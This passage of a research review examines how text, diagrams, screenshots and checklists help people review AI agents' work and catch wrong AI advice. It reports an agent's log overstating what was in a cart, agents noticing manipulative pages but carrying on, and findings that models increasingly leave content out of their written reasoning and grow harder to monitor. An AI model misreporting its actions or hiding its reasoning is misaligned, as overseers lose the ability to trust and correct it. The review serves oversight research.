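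Neither workload nor self-rated awareness differed significantly between the graphics. The unaided session always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvements. The most important limitation for a designer choosing a form is that the six graphics differed in more than their level and type. Numbers, coloured shapes, lines and a graph take different amounts of effort to read, which could have affected the scores.

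### Separating form from amount

Experiments on operators' displays seldom give people the same information in two media. A 1991 study by Shekhar and colleagues, cited by Daronnat and colleagues, came closer. It tested head-up displays for car navigation and found that, in fast-changing scenes, people responded to icons in about a third of the time they needed for letters and numbers. The icons had obvious meanings, but it is harder to design such an icon for an agent's reason for rejecting a plan than for "turn left". In the missile game, numbers were among the most helpful additions, so icons are not always better, even when people are in a hurry.

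Sanders and colleagues (2014) studied how modality and transparency influence trust in human-robot interaction. The base-defence task would be a good place to start studying their effect on performance. An experiment could show one group the agent's reasoning and projections in text boxes and show another group the same facts in icons and charts. Some of the agent's proposals are wrong, so the experiment could measure whether either format helps people reject them. A shorter time limit could test whether the result changes when people have to hurry.

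## Reviewing what a language-model agent did on a computer

Operators of drones and power plants watch their machines at work, but people who give a language-model agent a task, such as ordering food or comparing prices on the web, often do something else until it finishes. They then have minutes instead of seconds to review the result, but there may be a lot to review.

What they review is the *trace*, the record of steps, reasoning text and screenshots that the agent leaves behind. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user, leaves a typical one. The wording in the right-hand column is invented:

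| Part of the trace | What it contains | Example from a pizza order |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take, which the user can edit first | "Open the restaurant's website. Find the pizza. Add it to the cart." |
| Action descriptions | A line for each click, scroll or entry | "Clicked 'Add to cart'." |
| Reasoning text | The motive for an action | "The menu lists a Hawaiian pizza, which matches the request." |
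| Screenshots | Images of the browser, taken at regular intervals | The cart, with its items and prices |

Magentic-UI also summarises each group of actions and gives a final answer. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. While the agent runs, the user can watch the browser live or take it over, and the agent needs approval for anything irreversible.

The language model writes the plan, the descriptions and the reasoning, and its account can disagree with the screenshots, which record what was in the browser. In a study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant read in the text log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed two.

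### Small errors in a long record

That participant was one of 12 in the first of three studies. All of them worked for a large technology company and were familiar with such agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at the same time:

- add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart
- find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website and save their names and links in an alphabetical file
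- work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits

Excluding runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down through a section whose heading was already on the screen. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer.

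Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed odd. This can catch an absurd result but miss an estimated ticket price, because the resulting total looks normal. Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps, which helps explain why they did not read everything.

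An error could go uncorrected even when the person noticed it. One person saw that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that five were "probably good enough". People also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what was available, which makes it hard to say what a correct result would have been.

Four participants said they preferred the visual parts of the trace, and one preferred the text. Five wanted highlights on the screenshots, and one asked for a flow diagram of the steps. Every participant had both the text and the screenshots, so the study cannot show which form would have exposed more errors on its own.

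### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows for their order, with a frame around actions that the agent repeated.
- The cited summary was a short text that justified the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshots.
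- The checklist had two parts. One listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the other listed the assumptions behind the answer.

All three led to screenshots with the relevant details highlighted in yellow, and the full trace was always available. The researchers made the summaries and highlights by hand from real runs of Magentic-UI with the language model GPT-4o. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether each result was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

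| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of wrong results | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgments of right results | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each design had its own three tasks, and only two of those had wrong results, so one unusually obvious error among the checklist's tasks could account for the whole difference. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the checklist than with the flowchart, and they consulted the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some of the checklist's advantage may have come from this extra checking, which people did partly because the checklist contained so little information about how the agent had worked.

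The comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common justification was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

The aquarium task shows how this can happen. A flowchart of it might have the steps "find the pass prices", "find the ticket prices", "multiply by four visits" and "subtract". If a child's ticket costs $30 but the agent can't find the price and estimates $25, four tickets come to $100 instead of $120, and the reported saving is $20 too low. The flowchart would look the same either way, because each box names only what the agent set out to do. Readers have little reason to suspect a mistake in a tidy diagram of steps they would have taken themselves.

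A checklist shows the missing price on a separate line. One participant ranked it first because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other two designs had made the result seem more certain than it was. This advantage comes more from the content than the form. The designers could have coloured the "find the ticket prices" box yellow and written "child's price estimated" in it, and the researchers suggest trying a flowchart with assumptions. Until someone tests that design, the study is evidence against leaving out the assumptions, but much weaker evidence against diagrams.

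The checklist was also the most popular of the four displays on average. The flowchart came third, just ahead of the full trace. But when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking, the full trace came first and the flowchart last. These participants apparently knew that the full trace had the details, even though they liked reading it least. Individual rankings varied widely.

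### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new interface built around the checklist. It kept the full trace and added a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark (not known) or a red cross (contradicted), with the assumptions listed below. Clicking any item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence. Twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and the standard trace for another four, in a balanced order. Half of the agent's results were wrong. The agent used the newer GPT-5. Participants could look things up in a browser, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

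Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The new interface reduced the time people took to correctly find an error (g = −0.65), barely changed accuracy (0.18), and raised people's confidence when they missed an error (0.85).

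The accuracy figures were 73 percent with the standard trace and 77 percent with the new interface, or 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. From these and the published average confidence ratings, one can work out how the judgments divided:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
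| Confidence on catching a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence on accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with the new interface as with the standard trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people rejected with the standard trace but accepted with the new interface.

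The gain in speed is also uncertain. If the 13 judgments on each side are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 91 seconds faster to 9 seconds slower. Across all the tasks, the new interface saved only 12 seconds out of 233.

The confidence ratings are the most troubling part. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong result were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), and their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new interface the two ratings were almost equal (4.82 and 4.71), so a reviewer's confidence no longer indicated whether the agent had succeeded. There were only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the published interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

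The green ticks are a likely cause, as the researchers also suspect. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a tick for any requirement recorded as met in the trace, even if the record was false. In the pizza order, a requirement such as "three items in the cart" would have had a green tick. One participant distrusted the ticks because they couldn't show degrees of confidence. But participants generally tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere.

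Access to a browser may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, because many participants redid the task themselves. Few people would do that in everyday use, as some participants pointed out, and it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Agents have improved since these runs and probably make fewer such mistakes now. Reviewing their work is not necessarily easier, though, because someone who has approved fifty correct orders in a row may not look closely at the next one.

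### Looking things up in a long run

Some agents work for hours and leave traces too long to read through. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for such agents, in which each one has a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk gives several views of the run, including a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a console with the commands the agent ran.

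Eight people used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, and the Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for the same agent, to answer a similar set about another. In one run the agent was training an image classifier, and in the other it was improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. People took 38 percent less time per question with AgentGUI, averaging 90 seconds compared with 145 (p = 0.023). They answered 93 percent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the Hermes Dashboard (p = 0.031). One person scored 50 percent with the Hermes Dashboard, and without that score its average would have been about 84 percent.

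People saved 59 seconds per question when asked how the agent had divided its time. The p-value is 0.008, the lowest the test can produce with eight people, so all eight must have been faster. Larkin and Simon would recommend a diagram for this sort of question. A timeline shows durations as lengths, while a reader of a plain log has to find two times and subtract.

Both dashboards offered the same categories of information, and the quiz told people where to look for it, so the comparison comes closer than most to testing presentation alone. But each dashboard combined graphics with text, so the results can't be attributed specifically to one or the other. The questions also asked people to find facts in the record, not to judge whether the agent had done its job. The participant with the pizza order easily looked up the number of items in the log.

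AgentGUI can also have a second language model check the agent's work. This "manager" divides the task into criteria and compares each one with the transcript and the files the agent produced. In a separate test with small agents that had to create 15 files, one such audit raised one agent's completion rate from 44 to 78 percent. Software could perhaps produce a checklist like the handmade one this way, with ticks based on the files as well as the agent's account. But the test counted only whether the files existed, and someone would still have to measure how often the ticks were wrong.

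### A tree of decisions

A research agent's run is even harder to review, because there may be no single correct answer. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers about the agents they used. Two described errors that a reviewer would miss by checking only the plan. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. The other had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan and only later found a programming error that affected the result.

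Atlas draws the run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, each of the agent's steps is a node, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. Atlas can also show the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings as a list, a timeline, a table, clusters, a plot with two axes or a network of links.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two research questions. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question and produced about 170 items per run, most of them papers it had found. Each researcher then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run with Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other with a standard workspace made up of a chat panel and a document viewer. The standard workspace contained the full transcript, including the directions the agent had postponed or ruled out, and the researchers could ask the agent for summaries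 or diagrams.

| Median rating | Standard workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what it produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0005), and 13 of the 14 participants preferred Atlas overall. Both workspaces contained the information about abandoned directions, so its arrangement must explain much of the difference. One participant described Atlas as having "much of the same information" in a form that was easier to take in. People often failed to find the abandoned directions in the transcript, so the tree diagram again seems to have saved them a search. Eight participants also used the tree as a list of ideas to come back to.

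A visualization researcher preferred the table to the network because it was easier to interpret, and later could not tell why Atlas had grouped papers into particular clusters. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace, and two of them attributed this to still learning Atlas.

All of these results are self-ratings. As Suh and colleagues acknowledge, nobody tested whether people understood the runs better or spotted more mistakes. The checklist interface is a reason for caution, because it also left people feeling better informed without helping them catch more errors. Atlas's tree may do better because it shows the options the agent rejected, which a simple flowchart leaves out. However, the reasons on its branches again come from the agent itself.

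The best evidence that the tree can correct a mistake comes from one of the six participants who kept using Atlas for about a week. This participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. The tree served the same purpose here as the screenshot did in the pizza order. Because the tree was partly text, the contrast between a summary and a detailed record may matter more than the contrast between words and pictures.

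Suh and colleagues mention a similar system, Graph of Trace, which draws an agent's steps and their dependencies as a network while the agent works. Experts found the network easier to interpret than raw dialogue and logs. This result supports the same conclusion, but the same reservation about ratings applies.

### Watching the plan and the browser together

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people protect an agent from dark patterns when they watch it work. Dark patterns are deceptive designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, doing eight others. The agent's plan appeared as text beside its actions. Viewers could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip ahead if they disagreed.

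People avoided the trick more often when supervising the agent than when working on their own in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With pre-ticked boxes and other bad defaults, for example, the share who avoided harm rose from 33 to 80 percent. Supervisors often avoided the trick without recognising it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

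People found the combination of text and moving pictures hard to follow. Eight described switching between the two panels and often missed actions as the screen changed. A few gave up on the browser and relied on the plan alone. Wickens's theory would predict that the panels compete for visual attention, because both have to be watched. The text also didn't explain the agent's reasons, which people most wanted to know. Thirteen had to guess at them, for instance whether the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

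Supervisors also paid less attention to anything the agent did not interact with. One person said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." The experiment did not vary the form of the explanation, so it cannot show whether a different layout would have helped. It does suggest that even a complete view of the browser draws people's attention to the agent's steps and away from the alternatives.

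### Whether to believe the reasoning text

A reviewer uses the words in a trace to learn what the agent did and why. The pizza log was wrong about what the agent did, and a screenshot could have shown the error. But a screenshot cannot confirm why the agent took an action, and a fluent explanation may not give the real cause.

Even so, reasoning text can reveal things that a picture would not. In an earlier part of their research, Tang and colleagues had agents write down their reasons before each action. Some agents noted that a page was manipulative but went along with it anyway, because avoiding the trick would have taken extra steps. A screenshot of the result would show a ticked box, but not that the agent had noticed the trick. Noticing the trick and carrying on is a more serious fault than overlooking it, and a supervisor would want to know about it before giving the agent another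 task.

Reviewers may not be able to count on such admissions for much longer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. OpenAI considered this reassuring, since such models will struggle to keep anything out of that reasoning. The outlook had worsened by December. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

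One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps. They have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

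This research is mainly about automated monitors, often language models, that read another agent's actions and reasoning. A person reviewing a trace depends on the same text and will usually read less of it. Reviewers should give more weight to a problem that appears in the text than to the absence of one. If an agent writes "I could not find the child's price, so I will estimate it", that is worth acting on. If it never mentions a missing price, it may have found the price or estimated it without writing that down.

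### What the screenshots show and what they miss

Screenshots don't depend on the agent's willingness or ability to explain itself. If it writes down no reasoning at all, they can still show which website it used, what it typed, which filters and boxes it ticked, what the page displayed and what ended up in the cart. For the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website. (The participant decided to trust it anyway.)

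Reviewers can also have trouble finding details in a screenshot. One participant in the checklist study struggled to locate a small detail on a crowded page until the new interface highlighted it. But because highlights direct reviewers' attention, reviewers come to depend on how they are chosen. In a working product, another language model would probably choose them.

Screenshots do not show everything that matters. Magentic-UI takes them at intervals, so a brief error message could appear and disappear between them. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their materials, they found some screenshots taken before the page had loaded and others that did not include the text the agent cited because it was further down the page. They replaced these by hand, which an ordinary user cannot do. Calculations and changes to files may leave nothing to see in the browser, such as when a program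 limits a calculation to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

Screenshots are also poor at showing what the agent failed to do. An image of the recipe website looks complete even though the missing recipes are just below its lower edge. Ten images of the pages an agent visited do not show the better source it never opened. Several participants worried about this, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been thorough. The agent's text can supply this information only if the agent recorded where it looked and what it could not find.

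A reviewer can see evidence of an agent's assumption without recognising it. The aquarium's website has a box to tick for residents of Washington State, who pay a different price, and the agent consistently left it empty. Only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed that it had assumed the family lived elsewhere. One was watching at the right moment, and the other knew because the agent had asked. The empty box is visible in a screenshot, but it looks like any other empty box. A line of text that reads "Assumes you do not live in Washington" would be much harder to overlook.

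## Detecting wrong advice from text, diagrams and image highlights

A program that only suggests a diagnosis or argues for the answer to a puzzle takes no actions, so it is not an agent, and its user is not quite a supervisor. But rejecting bad advice from such a program is a lot like stopping an agent's bad action, and experiments on advice have two advantages over most experiments with agents. Several present the same information in different forms, and some deliberately include wrong advice and count how often people accept it.

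### One argument as text or as a graph

In *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people each solved 15 puzzles with help from a language model. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw the model's rationale (its argument for one of the possible answers) and answered again. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer. Some people read the rationales as text with headings and bullet points. Others saw them as graphs, with statements in boxes and lines showing which statements supported or contradicted others.

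Each person got either verbal or visual puzzles. One kind of verbal puzzle asks when somebody could have gone somewhere. Suppose Maria was at the gym from 6 to 8, in a shop from 8 to 11 and at work from 12 until the park closed at 5. A simple graph of the argument would be:

```
Gym, 6–8   ──┐
Shop, 8–11 ──┼──> Only 11–12 is free ──> Park at 11–12
Work, 12–5 ──┘
```

If the middle box read "Only 9–10 is free", a reader could follow the lines back to the shop and see the conflict. A visual puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver picks the shape that completes the pattern. In a diagram for such a puzzle, a box might contain "Each row has one circle", which the reader has to check against the grid.

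The program built one argument per puzzle and derived both the text and the diagram from it, so their content matched. In the diagram, though, each box showed only a few words until the person pointed at it, and some branches stayed hidden until the person opened them. People who skipped these steps saw less of the argument than people who read the text.

Wang and colleagues used four measures. For example, someone might accept eight of the ten right rationales and two of the five wrong ones. After rejecting the other three wrong ones, they might find the correct answer twice and choose a different wrong answer once.

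| Measure | Definition | This person |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong rationales followed, out of all wrong ones | 2/5 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | Right rationales rejected, out of all right ones | 2/10 = 20% |
| Error correction | Wrong rationales replaced by the correct answer, out of all wrong ones | 2/5 = 40% |
| Appropriate reliance | Right ones accepted plus wrong ones rejected, out of all 15 | 11/15 = 73% |

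Someone who accepted everything would still score 67 percent for appropriate reliance, so that measure can hide a complete failure to catch errors.

The next table shows the effect of graphs relative to text, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" are not in the paper but are derived from its published interaction terms. Wang and colleagues report none of these figures as significant.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
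|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 (p = 0.033) | about +11 |
| Under-reliance | about +3 | +18.6 (p < 0.001) |
| Error correction | +12.7 (p = 0.040) | −23.3 (p < 0.001) |
| Appropriate reliance | about +3 | −16.5 (p < 0.001) |

On hard verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-reliance by 20 percentage points (p = 0.002). Each person saw four wrong rationales for hard puzzles, so graphs prevented slightly less than one mistake per person on average. Appropriate reliance hardly changed, because most rationales were right and graph readers may have rejected a few more of the right ones. This tradeoff would be worthwhile for a supervisor whenever a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

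Wang and colleagues conclude that graphs did not help on easy verbal puzzles, but each person saw only one wrong rationale for an easy puzzle. If the overall figure of 14.4 weights easy and hard puzzles equally, as is usual in such models, over-reliance on the easy ones fell by about 9 points, so graphs may still have helped there, but less.

The ratings were opposite to performance. On verbal puzzles, people with graphs were less satisfied than people with text, by about three quarters of a point, and found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, they were more satisfied by about the same amount and found the graphs more engaging and helpful, although they did worse with them. They also spent less time on each visual puzzle with graphs (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). Wang and colleagues suspect that a neat structure made people feel they understood without checking.

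On verbal puzzles, graphs seem to have helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Graphs reduced over-reliance by 19.5 points (p = 0.024) among people who scored high on this trait, but made no reliable difference for the others. The high scorers also became more likely to reject correct rationales.

### Why the graphs failed on visual puzzles

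Wang and colleagues explain the reversal as a mismatch, much as the theory of cognitive fit does. A verbal puzzle consists of inferences, and the graph's boxes and lines show them one by one. A visual puzzle depends on what the shapes look like, and the graph turns their appearance into abstract statements. The person then has to keep the grid in mind while working through a second diagram. Wickens's theory supports part of this, since a graph competes with the grid for spatial processing more than text does.

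The kind of error may matter as much as the kind of puzzle. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 rationales for wrong answers. Half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles, and 43 percent contained false or invented evidence, especially in visual ones. A diagram of inferences can make a bad inference stand out, but a false statement about the grid looks like a true one until somebody checks the grid. The flowchart of a computer agent's work had the same weakness, because estimating a ticket price did not change the flowchart's shape. This can explain why graphs didn't help with the visual puzzles, but not why they did worse than text. The shorter viewing time may partly explain that.

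The experiment tested only one kind of graph, an argument map, so the map's failure on visual puzzles is not evidence against pictures in general. People asked instead for highlighting on the puzzle itself, as did 12 of the 44 text readers whose comments the researchers analysed.

### Text and highlights on chest X-rays

A saliency map does put the explanation on the image. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such maps with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the clinician judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Every clinician got 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with text and 20 with both. They believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same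 image classifier made all the suggestions and was right 70 percent of the time.

The text came from a model trained on radiologists' reports and could describe a finding's size, severity and certainty, while the maps only marked regions. The experiment therefore compares two realistic explanations with different content, rather than the same content shown as text and as a map.

Across all the X-rays, the clinicians' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone (p < 0.05 for both). Either difference amounts to roughly one more misjudgment for every 15 wrong suggestions.

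Clinicians agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time when its advice came with a text explanation, compared with an average of 63.8 percent otherwise. Agreeing more often usually helps when the AI is usually right, which may be why the overall results hardly differed. If an agent were right 99 percent of the time, agreeing more often would look even better on average, but the supervisor would miss more of the few errors they are there to catch.

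Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be accurate even when the AI's suggestion is wrong. For example, the AI might suggest pneumonia and accurately describe a shadow on the left lung when the real cause is a partly collapsed lung. When wrong suggestions came with mostly correct explanations, clinicians were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI if they read a text explanation than if they got no explanation.

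When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, clinicians did better with text than with a map (by 6.6 points) or with both (by 5.7 points). This fits the same pattern of clinicians tending to go along with the text whether or not it was any good, so it isn't good evidence in favour of text.

Combining text with a map worked best when good explanations came with right suggestions and poor explanations with wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a map alone. Some of the study's effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but the boost from the combination still was. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the suggestion, accuracy with the combination fell by 3.9 points (p = 0.06), and a clinician cannot tell beforehand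 which kind of case they have. The combination is therefore promising only to the extent that the AI's explanations are poor when its suggestions are wrong.

An incorrect map can help clinicians detect wrong advice. If the AI suggests pneumonia but the map highlights a shoulder, they can quickly see that something is wrong. When clinicians rightly disagreed with the AI, they rated maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. Their ratings of text explanations did not follow this pattern, perhaps because errors are harder to notice in fluent text.

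Text does not always make people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 percent, which would take someone from 70 to 73 percent correct. This increase is borderline, since its 95 percent interval begins at no effect. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice, but they also did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

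### Putting text and graphics together

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, matched the content of their verbal and visual explanations more closely than Kayser and colleagues did. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects used to calculate how each new observation changes the probabilities of the other variables. In one example, a sunscreen may cause an invented skin disease. The text described how using the sunscreen "moderately increases" the probability of the disease, and the graphics showed this by colouring the observation a certain shade of green. Animations traced the paths through the network that the text described.

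The 124 participants got text, graphics, both, or just the plain network. Each kind of explanation helped people answer questions about how observations affected the disease and each other. Having both was better than text without graphics for questions about paths, and better than graphics without text for questions about the impact of an observation. This is about what one would expect, since a path is easier to follow on a diagram and a word like "moderately" is easier to read than a shade of green. The people who got text also saw the network, so the experiment didn't test text by itself. The network made no mistakes, so the experiment measured understanding rather than error detection.

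Adding a graphic to text does not guarantee better understanding. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared no explanation, a text explanation, and text with a graph for recommendations made to a group of people. Neither tested nor self-rated understanding differed significantly between the three conditions.

Szymanski and colleagues proposed hybrids of text and graphics in 2021, after testing each format on experts and lay users. The lay users preferred the graphics but understood the text better, and adding text to the graphics improved the lay users' understanding. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues later tried the idea in a health app that suggested ways for people with chronic pain to cope with flare-ups, described in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*. The app's graphic showed which themes in a person's pain log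 had led to a suggestion, and its text gave the reason, for example that negative emotions make pain feel worse.

The 262 participants used the app with one form and then with both, and they strongly preferred having both. But the hybrid contained more information than either form alone, and everyone saw it second, so practice may have raised its ratings. The effect on other ratings is uncertain because the workshop paper found a difference only in perceived usefulness, whereas the journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), also reports significant gains in trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction, with the same number of participants. Both versions found that people with a high need for cognition were more favourable to single forms. None of these ratings shows whether the hybrid would help someone notice an unsuitable suggestion.

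### Explaining by conversation

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no advantage for text, although lay users may have understood text better in a 2021 study. Schmude and colleagues showed 30 people the same flowchart of how an Austrian algorithm predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Ten people read comments added to the flowchart, ten clicked buttons to reveal the comments, and ten heard the researcher explain the flowchart and could ask questions throughout.

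Participants then estimated other job-seekers' chances and explained from memory how the algorithm would treat them. The researchers looked for six "facets" of understanding in what participants said, such as explaining, applying and empathising. People who had read the comments had more trouble understanding, and one said, "I find it easier when someone explains something to me." People in the dialogue group showed more empathy, interpretation and reflection on their own views.

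The dialogue group also talked more, which gave them more chances to show a facet of understanding. Empathy with a job-seeker helps people judge whether the algorithm is fair, but does little to help a supervisor predict what it will do. The groups also differed in age, with the readers between 23 and 49 and the dialogue group between 26 and 69. The results are a good reason to let people ask questions, but they don't establish that dialogue helps anyone catch a mistake. A human researcher did the explaining, whereas a chatbot could do real damage if it invented answers.

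The conflict with the 2021 result is weaker than it looks, because Schmude and colleagues compared three ways of adding information to a flowchart and never tested text by itself.

### Preferred forms and effective forms

| Study | Better liked | Better results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, verbal puzzles | Text | Graph |
| Wang and colleagues, visual puzzles | Graph | Text |
| Kayser and colleagues | Text, closely followed by text with a map | No overall difference; map or both when the AI was wrong |
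| Szymanski's 2021 study, lay users | Graphics | Text |
| Schmude and colleagues | Dialogue and interactive version | Dialogue, on some facets |

In the first four rows, people preferred one form of explanation but performed better with another. The preferred form was text in some cases and graphics in others. A designer cannot solve this by always choosing the less popular form, because in the driving experiment by Silva and colleagues, sentences were both the favourite and among the best at preventing over-reliance.

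The comparison is also rougher than the table suggests. Kayser and colleagues asked clinicians to rank four conditions they had all used, and saliency maps came last, behind no explanation at all. Each person in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw only one form, so the ratings show how satisfied people were with it, not which form they would have chosen. Wang and colleagues report that *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) also found a partial split, in which people considered graphs more intuitive than charts of feature contributions but sometimes understood text better.

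One reason for the split is that a form of explanation that helps people notice errors also makes the system look worse, which is a problem for anybody who evaluates explanations by questionnaire. Nearly a quarter of the people who used graphs for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, and one complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." Some of their dissatisfaction may have been a correct judgment of rationales that were wrong a third of the time. Similarly, the clinicians thought the AI with saliency maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate.

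### Using these results for live supervision

People in these experiments could take their time. The clinicians spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding a map to text took just 0.3 seconds more, but only because they were already spending over 40 seconds. A firefighting supervisor with three seconds could not read the text, let alone compare it with the map. The 20-point advantage of graphs on hard verbal puzzles also came from people who had time to follow the lines.

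People who have time do not always use it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first guess, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Explanations showed feature contributions as text, as a bar chart or as highlights in the data table, and one group got no explanation. The analysis covered 283 people.

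People took about 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The chart and the text gave the same information, and their intervals overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether people decided faster with the chart. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

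Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people who took this test missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because this was the easiest case and the AI agreed with the answer they had already chosen. People generally took about half as long to decide when the AI agreed with them. A supervisor probably also decides faster when an agent's action looks sensible, and so may not read an explanation of a plausible mistake, whatever its form.

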